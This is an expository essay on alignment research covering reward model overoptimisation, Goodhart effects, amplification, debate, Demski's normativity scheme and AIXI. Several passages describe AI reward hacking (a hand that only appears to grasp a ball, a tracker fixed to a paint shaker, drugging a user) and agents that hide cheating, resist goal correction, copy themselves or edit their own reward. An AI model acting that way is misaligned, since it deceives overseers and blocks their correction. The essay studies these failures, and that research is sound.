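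Some AI safety researchers argue that any highly capable agent will need a learned utility function, because nobody could write one by hand. An agent might be built to fill the universe with paperclips, for example. If its utility depends on what it sees, its designers have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like, and the agent loses utility whenever it looks away from the paperclips. New sensors could also break the function. If utility instead depends on the agent's internal description of the world, the designers have to understand that description in advance, even though it will change as the agent learns. Chess and Go avoid these problems because their rules fix both the description of the board and the goal.

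This is a good reason to expect learned rewards outside games. But critics reply that the argument conflates rewards, values, reward models and utility functions, and that an agent needn't contain a utility function at all. AlphaGo learned to estimate value, but its rule for winning was fixed, so its success is much stronger evidence that values can be learned than that utilities can be.

Supporters of the argument also draw some optimistic conclusions. If an agent learns its utility function with the same kind of network that it uses for everything else, the function may generalise about as well as the agent's other abilities, and designers can correct it with more data. If planning leads to situations where the function fails, the agent may behave incoherently, which would limit the harm it could do. One critic objects that an agent can coherently maximise a faulty function and pursue a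 bizarre goal. This objection seems right, since an assistant that always chooses flattery is consistent but no more useful as a result.

### A gold model and its proxies

Measuring how far an assistant's predicted ratings depart from its real ones takes a very large number of human judgments. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated the scores from this *gold* model as the truth and trained smaller *proxy* models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons it labelled. They then trained an assistant to get high scores from a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

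The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original assistant, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early gain and β the later harm, and both differ between the two methods. (This β is unrelated to the penalty β above.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak score is 1.25, reached when the assistant picks the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives only 1.16. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

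Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

The assistant's size mattered less than expected. An assistant with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger assistants.

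Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same spread around 0. The expected gold score is then 1.5 for an answer with a proxy score of 3, and 3 for an answer with a proxy score of 6. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores still produces better answers on average.

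Gao and colleagues think the fall mostly happens because the assistant's answers become unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at any length. The assistant will then keep adding words after they stop helping.

The gold model is a convenient substitute for people, but it is a neural network like its proxies and may share some of their errors. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what people approve of and what they want. Christiano and colleagues' method once trained a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If human judges believe the hand has grasped the ball, their approval is the wrong target, however well the reward model predicts it.

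### Newer results on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score reached.

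For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score. A formula based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained only 80.3%. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. The √(log M) formula still fitted well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. These results suggest that the benefit of more data grows very slowly.

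A simplified model explains why. Suppose the true scores of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A question makes each answer relevant with probability p, and K is the permitted KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average improvement over the original assistant is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they give no information about any other answer. The assistant can therefore do no better than choose the best of roughly 2pM draws, and the best draw from a bell curve improves slowly as the number of draws grows. If p = 1 and K is large, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

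The formula also suggests that K, the assistant's divergence from its original behaviour, should grow roughly in line with log(pM), because a larger divergence offers no further improvement and risks overoptimisation. It is still unclear how well the exact formula applies to a real chat assistant, because real reward models do generalise to answers that nobody compared, and the experiments used no human judgments and didn't train an assistant by reinforcement learning.

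In the model used in the proof, if the proxy gives each answer its correct expected score given the comparisons, then maximising the proxy raises the average true score until it levels off, but never lowers it. The fall in the experiments must therefore come from proxies that give some answers higher scores than the comparisons justify.

Aouad and colleagues also cite a theoretical study by Marklund and colleagues (2026), in which an agent that optimises over a very large set of possible outcomes is very likely to do catastrophically badly. Other work they cite finds the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. Larger models and newer training methods have not removed the problem.

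### Why low average error is not enough

Suppose an assistant can give 10,001 answers to a question, and the original assistant is equally likely to give any of them. The reward model is exactly right about 10,000 answers. It gives the remaining answer a score of 5, although that answer is worthless and should score 0. The average error is 5/10,001, or about 0.0005. If every other answer scores less than 5, an assistant that maximises the reward will always give the worthless one.

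A KL penalty makes the change gradual. Suppose 9,900 of the correctly scored answers are worth 1 and the other 100 are worth 3. The best assistant under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Penalty β | Chance of the worthless answer | Average predicted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.01% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
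| 1 | 0.5% | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2.25 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 4.93 | 0.10 |

As the penalty weakens, the true score rises and then falls, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The reward model is the same in every row, so its average error on the original assistant's answers stays at 0.0005. With β = 0.5, training makes the worthless answer about 1,600 times as likely, so the average error on the new assistant's answers grows by the same factor, to about 0.8.

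More generally, if training makes no answer more than C times as likely as before, the average error can grow by at most a factor of C. This guarantee is useful when C is small, but training is supposed to make some rare, excellent answers much more likely. A limit strict enough to prevent all harmful changes would also prevent many helpful ones. The error bound for greedy play doesn't have this problem because it uses the maximum error, which is much harder to measure than the average.

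A reward model can also become more accurate with more data and still be unsafe to optimise. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved that the standard way of fitting a reward to comparisons finds the correct reward, given enough data, when that reward is a weighted sum of known features. An assistant trained on the fitted reward can still fail. A *pessimistic* fit, which gives low scores to answers whose reward the data leave uncertain, succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

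Aouad and colleagues also discuss a result by Skalse and colleagues (2022) about unhackable proxy rewards. A proxy is unhackable if no change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. Except in trivial cases, this requires the proxy to rank all possible policies in the same order as the true reward, which a learned reward is very unlikely to do.

### Rare but enormous errors

The penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the predicted reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. Its results depend on how quickly very large values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Otherwise, it is *light-tailed*, like a bell curve.

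Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original assistant's predicted rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, there are policies with both an arbitrarily high average predicted reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original assistant. The theorem covers language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy may be no more useful than the original assistant.

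For example, suppose the chance of a predicted reward above t is 1/t³. A reward above 10,000 then occurs once in a trillion answers. If a new assistant gives such answers once in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, its average predicted reward rises by at least about 10, while its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.02. With a threshold of a million and a frequency of one in 100,000, the average rises by just as much and the divergence is about 0.0003. If the predicted rewards followed a standard bell curve, the first change would produce a divergence of about 50,000.

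Light tails give a much better result, but only with further assumptions. If V and X are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, then the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(U/β), which is e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, selecting for large errors doesn't weaken the selection for high utility.

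Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models on thousands of texts and found mostly light-tailed rewards, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that would get unusually high scores. Producing the best of these texts 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 while increasing KL divergence by 13. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, but they found no sign of the extreme errors that their first theorem requires.

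They suggest that Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell because the errors were not independent of utility. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause problems. Suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except for middling answers (those with utility between −1 and 1), where it has random errors with a standard deviation of 2. A predicted score above 6 is then about a million times as likely to come from a middling answer with a large error as from an excellent answer, so selecting the highest scores produces middling answers.

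The theorem about heavy tails shows only that useless policies with high predicted rewards exist. Training may not find them, and a reward with an upper limit rules out this failure. But a limit can distort the goal: if a trading program's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, then once it reaches that loss, its reward is the same whether it loses another thousand pounds or another million.

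### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

Penalties help mainly by limiting how far training changes the assistant. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as ending training early and didn't improve the score at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Developers still have to decide where to stop, and they can't rely on the proxy score for this because it keeps rising after the true score has started to fall.

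Kwa and colleagues cite work by Laidlaw and colleagues showing that penalising changes in an agent's actions can be ineffective, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. For example, a driver who turns the wheel slightly differently at one junction may end up in another town. Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising changes in the situations the agent reaches instead, but Kwa and colleagues' result about heavy tails also applies to this kind of KL penalty.

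Another defence is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and distrust answers they disagree on. If four models score an answer 1 and a fifth scores it 5, the average is 1.8 and the lowest score is 1. Using the lowest score removes most of the incentive to exploit the fifth model's mistake. Christiano and colleagues used the average of an ensemble and asked people about the clips its members disagreed on most, although choosing clips this way made the results worse on some tasks.

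Research cited by Aouad and colleagues finds that ensembles and pessimistic scores reduce overoptimisation. But an ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. If every model has learned from the same comparisons that long answers are better, they will all overrate a very long answer, and their agreement will make the high score look reliable.

Fresh human labels can correct shared errors, because people judge the answers that the assistant has actually learned to produce. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each:

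R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With the invented values α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 8, training against one fixed reward model goes past the peak and gives a gold score of 1.35. Four stages, each with a new reward model, give 5.78. The second figure assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the stages become too short.

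Fresh labels are probably the best of these defences, because they provide new information about the errors that training has exposed. They are also expensive, and the next stage of training may still expose other errors after the known ones are corrected. KataGo's developer faced this problem even though Go has exact scores. For a chat assistant, new labels also have the same weakness as the old ones, because asking more people may not help if they can't see what is wrong with an answer.

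### Rewards from measured consequences

Rewarding agents for the measured results of their actions would reduce the dependence on human judgment. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience. They propose *grounded* rewards, based on measurements of the world such as exam results, profits, energy consumption and health data. These rewards would be closer to the game results used to train AlphaGo.

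No single measurement covers everything people want, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine measurements to suit each user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user could also say how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the network. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

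Rewarding measured outcomes has an advantage over rewarding predicted approval. Flattering a student during a Spanish lesson may get the lesson a high rating, but it won't improve the student's exam results. The measurements may be exact, but the choice of what to measure is still learned from people, and utility remains unspecified. Suppose a fitness reward is the average of steps divided by 10,000 and hours of sleep divided by 8. A day with 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep gets 1. A day with 40,000 steps and four hours of sleep gets 2.25, although few people would recommend it.

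Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives more alarming examples in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An agent could raise the user's step count by attaching their tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing them to exercise. It could increase their sleep by drugging them. Byrnes acknowledges that these examples simplify the proposal, because the user could give negative feedback and the reward would change.

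Byrnes agrees that this kind of correction works well today. If an agent does something unwanted, its developers can switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once agents can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. An agent trying to maximise the number of recorded steps would then have a reason to hide the paint shaker or prevent the user from changing its goal. In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects such failures to become a serious problem again in future systems, because programmers write reinforcement learning rewards in code rather than ordinary language.

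A more optimistic view is that developers will have to prevent this kind of cheating anyway, because an agent that cheats isn't useful. That gives them a strong reason to fix the failures they can see, but it helps less with failures that the agent conceals or that appear only in untested situations. How serious Byrnes's objection is therefore depends largely on whether agents become good at deceiving people before developers can reliably detect deception.

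Even if the reward were perfect, an agent's learned value estimate could differ from it, especially for a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. The agent usually compares plans using this estimate, since the reward comes only after it acts. Byrnes points out that people often avoid an addictive drug because they expect to regret taking it, even though taking it would be rewarding. Their learned values override the reward. The reward can correct the estimate after an ordinary mistake, but the correction may come too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

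## Iterated amplification: training towards judgments no person could make

Human feedback is much less useful when people can't tell which of two answers is better. Suppose a city wants an assistant to compare two designs for a public transit system. A good comparison would cover routes, costs, delays, construction and the needs of many groups of passengers, which is more than one person can weigh. The city could instead train the assistant on how well such systems turned out, but each new result would take ten years to arrive, as *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out.

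Paul Christiano proposed *iterated amplification* for such questions. It aims to train a model to reach the conclusion a person would reach after far more thought than anyone can give. Nobody can produce that conclusion to score the model against, so the method builds towards it from judgments that a person can make.

### Splitting questions and combining answers

Each round of training has four steps.

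1. A person takes a question and asks a smaller one that would help to answer it, such as which design costs less to maintain.
2. A copy of the current model answers the smaller question. The person can ask several of these, and a separate copy answers each one.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, without splitting the question.

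The first three steps are the amplification, and the fourth is usually called *distillation*. The next round uses the improved model.

At first the model's answers are random, so the person effectively works alone and the model learns to answer only the easiest questions. Its answers then help the person with slightly harder questions. Suppose every question splits into two and training works perfectly. The model's answer then reflects one human judgment after one round, three after two rounds, and 2,047 after 11 rounds, though no person has to consider more than two smaller answers at a time.

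To save the person's time, Christiano and his co-authors also train a second model to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers. Learning to do this should take much less data than learning to answer the questions.

Combining answers about a transit system requires value judgments, such as how much extra cost a shorter journey is worth. The scheme defines a good answer only implicitly, through how the person splits questions and combines answers, and the model is supposed to learn this definition along with everything else.

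### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compares iterated amplification with AlphaGo Zero, which trains its network to copy the better moves that its search finds. In iterated amplification, the model takes the place of the network, and a person consulting several copies of the model takes the place of the search.

Christiano is interested in this scheme mainly for safety, because it doesn't need a reward function. If developers had a procedure that improved a model's decisions without changing their aims, they could repeat it many times and get a very capable model that still did what people wanted. Christiano doesn't think a tree search for some simple goal in the real world would qualify. Letting the model think for longer might, if its aims start close enough to the right ones.

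The comparison is weakest on scoring. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, noted that someone eventually wins a game of Go, which stops the network's estimates from departing from reality entirely. Another commenter replied that amplification is grounded too, because the splitting ends at questions the person answers without help. Steiner accepted this for the collection of training data. But even a game between two terrible players has a winner, so every simulated game of Go provides a signal a simulated consultation lacks. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for his experiments.

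As an extreme case, suppose the person answers every question by putting the same question to the model and repeating its answer. Every round of training would then leave the model's answer unchanged, even if it was wrong, just as a table with 7 in every position was consistent in the three-move game. Splitting questions helps only if it eventually produces ones that someone can answer directly.

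### Experiments with known answers

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the scheme on five artificial tasks. In one, the model received a rule that sends each of 64 items to one of the same 64, with no two sent to the same item, and had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 applications. To find where an item ends up after 12 applications, one can ask which item it reaches after six, and then which item that one reaches after six more. The other tasks included finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points and working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables.

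A hand-written program, rather than a person, split the questions into subquestions and combined the answers. The model learned all five tasks without seeing the correct final answers. It learned almost as fast as a model trained on those answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. Amplification required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the task, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of correct answers.

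Route-finding is the most interesting case because the program queries the model with the same question it is trying to answer. To find the first step from x to y, it gets one candidate from the model and a second from either the model or a random choice among x's neighbours. It checks that both candidates are next to x, queries the model for each one's distance to y, and keeps the closer one. Early in training, those distances are guesses. But the program can look up whether two points are directly connected, so the model can learn which points are one step apart, then two, and so on.

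These experiments show that a model doesn't need exact final scores if it has exact facts and an exact rule for combining them. The facts and the rule determine every correct answer, much as the eight scored endings determined the value of the opening moves. With a transit system, people would have to use judgment to supply both. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split interesting real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. They are optimistic because human organisations often do much better than individuals, and because the person with several copies only has to do slightly better than one copy for training to make progress.

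### How errors accumulate

In the experiments, the program and model together were slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on the easier questions below them, because one hard question needs several correct smaller answers. This could become serious in a deep tree. If each question splits into two, a tree that extends ten levels below the original question contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 judgments. If each is right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

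0.999²⁰⁴⁷ ≈ 0.13.

For a 90% chance that all are right, the error rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000.

Many errors don't change the final answer, though. Suppose the question is the total cost of 1,024 items, and each estimate is typically wrong by £100 in a random direction. Most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about £3,200. But a bias of only £10 per item adds up to £10,240. Cancelling also doesn't help with a safety case in which every part has to hold, because a single missed fault invalidates the whole case.

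Some errors can be caught by checking the answers. It is easy to check that each step of a proposed route exists, even if the route was hard to find, and the program in the route-finding task returned a question mark when the model's answers failed such a check. It is harder to see how anyone could check a judgment of how much a longer commute matters. Where there is no check, the person could ask every question three times and take the majority answer, which would raise the chance that all 2,047 answers are right from 13% to 99.4%. But this again assumes that errors are independent, and copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes, which was also the problem with the 64 reviews of each proof in DeepSeek's system.

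Even if every judgment is right, the copies may together produce a harmful plan that none of them can recognize, because each sees only a small part of the problem. Distillation can also introduce errors, since a model can match the combined answers during training and behave differently on other questions. One commenter on Christiano's post considers making distillation safe the hardest part of the approach.

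### Debate

A judge can avoid most of the tree by looking only at the disputed part. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models answer a question, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge, who picks the winner. For example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of objections to its end, rather than compare everything about the two places.

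Counting primes shows how much work this can save. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice claims there are 173. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and since her two counts must add up to 173, at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat this. After ten halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A debate like this would follow only one path down the tree of 2,047 judgments. If the debaters were perfect and only the last judgment could go wrong, the verdict would be right 99.9% of the time.

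Irving and colleagues express this in terms of complexity theory. They replace the judge with a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice can win a debate about question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has a further statement x₂, and so on until H decides in her favor. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one model's proposed solution is limited to the class NP, which is probably much smaller.

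The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. Whether debate works with human judges depends on their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" reports one small experiment, in which two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing a few pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them, a protection that debates about text don't automatically have.

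*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a more recent theorem about how much of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can answer a yes-or-no question, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate where she has made a mistake, which takes log₂ s bits, and the judge reads that gate's output and its two inputs. If the 2,047 judgments were such gates, 14 bits would be enough. But the proof again assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power, so he always finds the mistake.

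### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A real opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A fast test shows that she is wrong, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor x to find out which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he challenges the wrong range, Alice's claim about it is true and she wins.

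This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that it arose naturally in experiments by Barnes (2020). An earlier solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), lets the honest debater win with limited computation, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large software change, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

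In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims until a person judges the last one. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if he was wrong in the other direction.

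A flaw that neither debater can find no longer helps Alice. Suppose she makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low and sends it to the judge, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and it is also 0 if she says that 90% is too high. Alice is also rewarded at the start if her answer to the original question agrees with Bob's estimate, but in the prime number example Bob knows that x isn't prime, so she gets almost nothing for that either.

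However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving many of their steps slightly low probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each smaller answer changes with probability at most ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether a majority do. Overturning the majority requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because an error in any step breaks it. Correct arguments that are not stable enough can lose, which makes the method less useful, but incorrect ones still can't win on average.

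The guarantees weaken as arguments get longer. An honest Alice's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, so training might have to detect very small differences in reward. The bound on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. The factor is 64 for two claims and over a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

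There is less evidence from experiments. Most of them use language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite three from 2023 and 2024 with some signs that debate makes judgments more accurate on standard datasets. The researchers could measure accuracy because those datasets come with answers. The results are encouraging for judges who know less than the debaters, but they are weak evidence about questions whose answers nobody has. They also don't test the theorem's assumption that the person's verdict on the last claim is always right.

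### Feedback that is never final

Abram Demski drops that assumption in *Learning Normativity* (2020). His main example is how children learn a language. They hear adults make mistakes, learn rules of grammar that don't always hold, and get corrections that are sometimes wrong. No text, rule or person defines correct usage, but nearly everyone learns it, and some people end up writing better than any of their teachers.

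Demski wants a machine to learn in this way, treating every kind of feedback as evidence that it may later reinterpret. It might discover, for instance, that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch. Developers can't just give the machine a fixed rule for making such discoveries, because that rule could be wrong too. If the machine learns the rule instead, it needs a higher-level rule for how to learn it, which could also be wrong. Demski proposes that the machine learn at every level at once, from feedback on both its answers and how it reached them.

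His first attempt uses *quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks the options in a distribution that people consider fairly safe, then picks at random from the top few percent instead of taking the best. This would help the assistant with 10,001 possible answers, which always gave the worthless one when it maximised its reward. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% gives the worthless answer about once in 100 times and otherwise gives one of the excellent answers worth 3, for an average true score of 2.97.

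The ranking and the safe distribution may also be wrong, so Demski has quantilizers choose those as well. Each candidate is a package containing an output, a way of ranking candidates, a safe distribution and a percentage. The process draws three packages, takes the ranking from one, the distribution from another and the percentage from the third, and uses them to select a new package. It repeats this until the distribution of packages stops changing. Feedback at any level then counts against the packages that conflict with it.

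Demski acknowledges that many distributions survive the process unchanged, and he expects lots of them to be crazy. Harmful packages at the start could select harmless-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear, leaving nothing for later feedback to correct. The scheme also turns feedback into changes in a fixed way, so it doesn't achieve the reinterpretation he wanted. He still prefers it in one respect to the ideal version of amplification, in which a person can consult unlimited helpers who have helpers of their own. He says that if people noticed a systematic flaw in how that arrangement reasons, they would have no systematic way to correct it.

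*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) compares Demski's scheme with two ideas from philosophy. The paper starts from the view that there is no fixed set of human values to learn. For instance, leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it is your sister's bachelorette party.

The first idea comes from Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, who deny that anyone can truly compare how much two people want the last cookie. The two can still adjust their estimates of each other until they agree on an exchange rate between their utilities, which settles who gets the cookie. This rate is a convention, and they could have agreed on a different one. An agreement reached this way could also harm other people, for example if the two agreed to rob a bank.

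The second is Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person should average the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose saving 15% of income has a utility of 10 for the future self, 6 for the present self and 3 for the past self, while saving 10% has utilities of 4, 9 and 7. With equal weights, saving 10% has the higher average, 6.7 to 6.3. If the future self counts for half and the others for a quarter each, saving 15% has the higher average, 7.25 to 6. Pettigrew offers considerations for choosing the weights, such as how much an earlier self sacrificed, but no rule that determines them.

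The survey judges Demski's scheme the most promising because it stays open to revision and is supposed to improve with each round. The second reason seems too generous, because each round improves on the last only if the packages doing the selecting have good judgment, and Demski warns that they may not.

None of these approaches requires an exact score for the final answer, but amplification and debate still depend on people being right about smaller things. Amplification relies on thousands of small judgments and facts, whereas debate relies on the judgment of one claim, which can be much easier to judge but must be judged correctly.

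Demski's approach allows any single piece of feedback to be wrong, but not all of it to be wrong in the same way. Suppose 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Any two people agree 52% of the time in both cases, so a machine given only the rate of agreement couldn't distinguish the two groups. It has to start with some reason to trust people more often than not. Demski accepts a version of this when he says his system must start out interpreting feedback in a benign way.

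## AIXI and AIQI: expected reward that no program can compute

Demski's scheme treats every piece of feedback as possibly mistaken. An agent called AIXI instead receives an exact numerical reward at each step, and its only goal is to collect as much reward as it can. It starts with no information about its environment except that some program could generate it, so its expected reward is an average over all such environments, and no program can compute that average.

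Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a definition of ideal behaviour in an unknown environment, and nobody could run it as a program. At each step, AIXI considers every program that would have printed its past observations and rewards in response to its past actions. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over these programs by weight. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the whole rule in one formula:

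a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{o_t r_t} … max_{a_{t+m}} Σ_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}} [r_t + … + r_{t+m}] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the number of steps AIXI looks ahead. The last sum covers every program q that, given the actions a_1 to a_{t+m}, prints exactly the observations and rewards from step 1 to step t+m. The alternating maxima and sums work backwards from the last step, as in the three-move game, but with chance in place of the opponent.

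Suppose only two programs fit the history so far. In the first, a 10-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the second, a 12-bit program, the rewards are swapped. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so with one step to go the expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right. If AIXI pulls the left lever and gets 0, the 10-bit program no longer fits the history.

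AIXI needs little experience to learn. Veness and colleagues show that if the shortest description of the true environment has K bits, the squared errors in AIXI's predicted probabilities add up to at most K ln 2 on average, however long it runs. For an environment of 1,000 bits, the limit is 693, so a probability can be wrong by more than 0.1 on at most about 69,000 steps, on average. The bound does not limit how much computation AIXI needs.

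### Why no program can compute AIXI

Part of the computation is possible in principle but would take too long. With four actions and ten possible combinations of observation and reward, looking 20 steps ahead means examining 40²⁰ sequences, or about 10³². A faster computer would shorten that search, but it would not make the sum over programs computable, because some programs run forever without printing their next observation and no general method can identify all of them.

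*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that AIXI is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then run this program and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts. After the first deviation, it would give a reward of 1 at every step. This environment is itself a program, so it has some positive weight w in AIXI's average.

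If AIXI acts as predicted, it receives only rewards of 0 and learns to expect them, so the value it assigns to continuing this way eventually falls below w. But deviating is worth at least w, because the environment with weight w is consistent with everything AIXI has observed and would give a reward of 1 from then on. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

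### Limit computable and still undecidable

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it can't guide practical research. They show that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an endless future, is not limit computable for at least some choices of the programming language that determines the weights. There are two obstacles.

The first obstacle is that two actions can have the same value. A program's estimates for them may then keep switching order forever, so its choice of action never settles even though both estimates converge. Accepting an *ε-optimal* policy, one whose value is always within ε of the best, removes this obstacle, because the program can then keep its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by a fixed margin.

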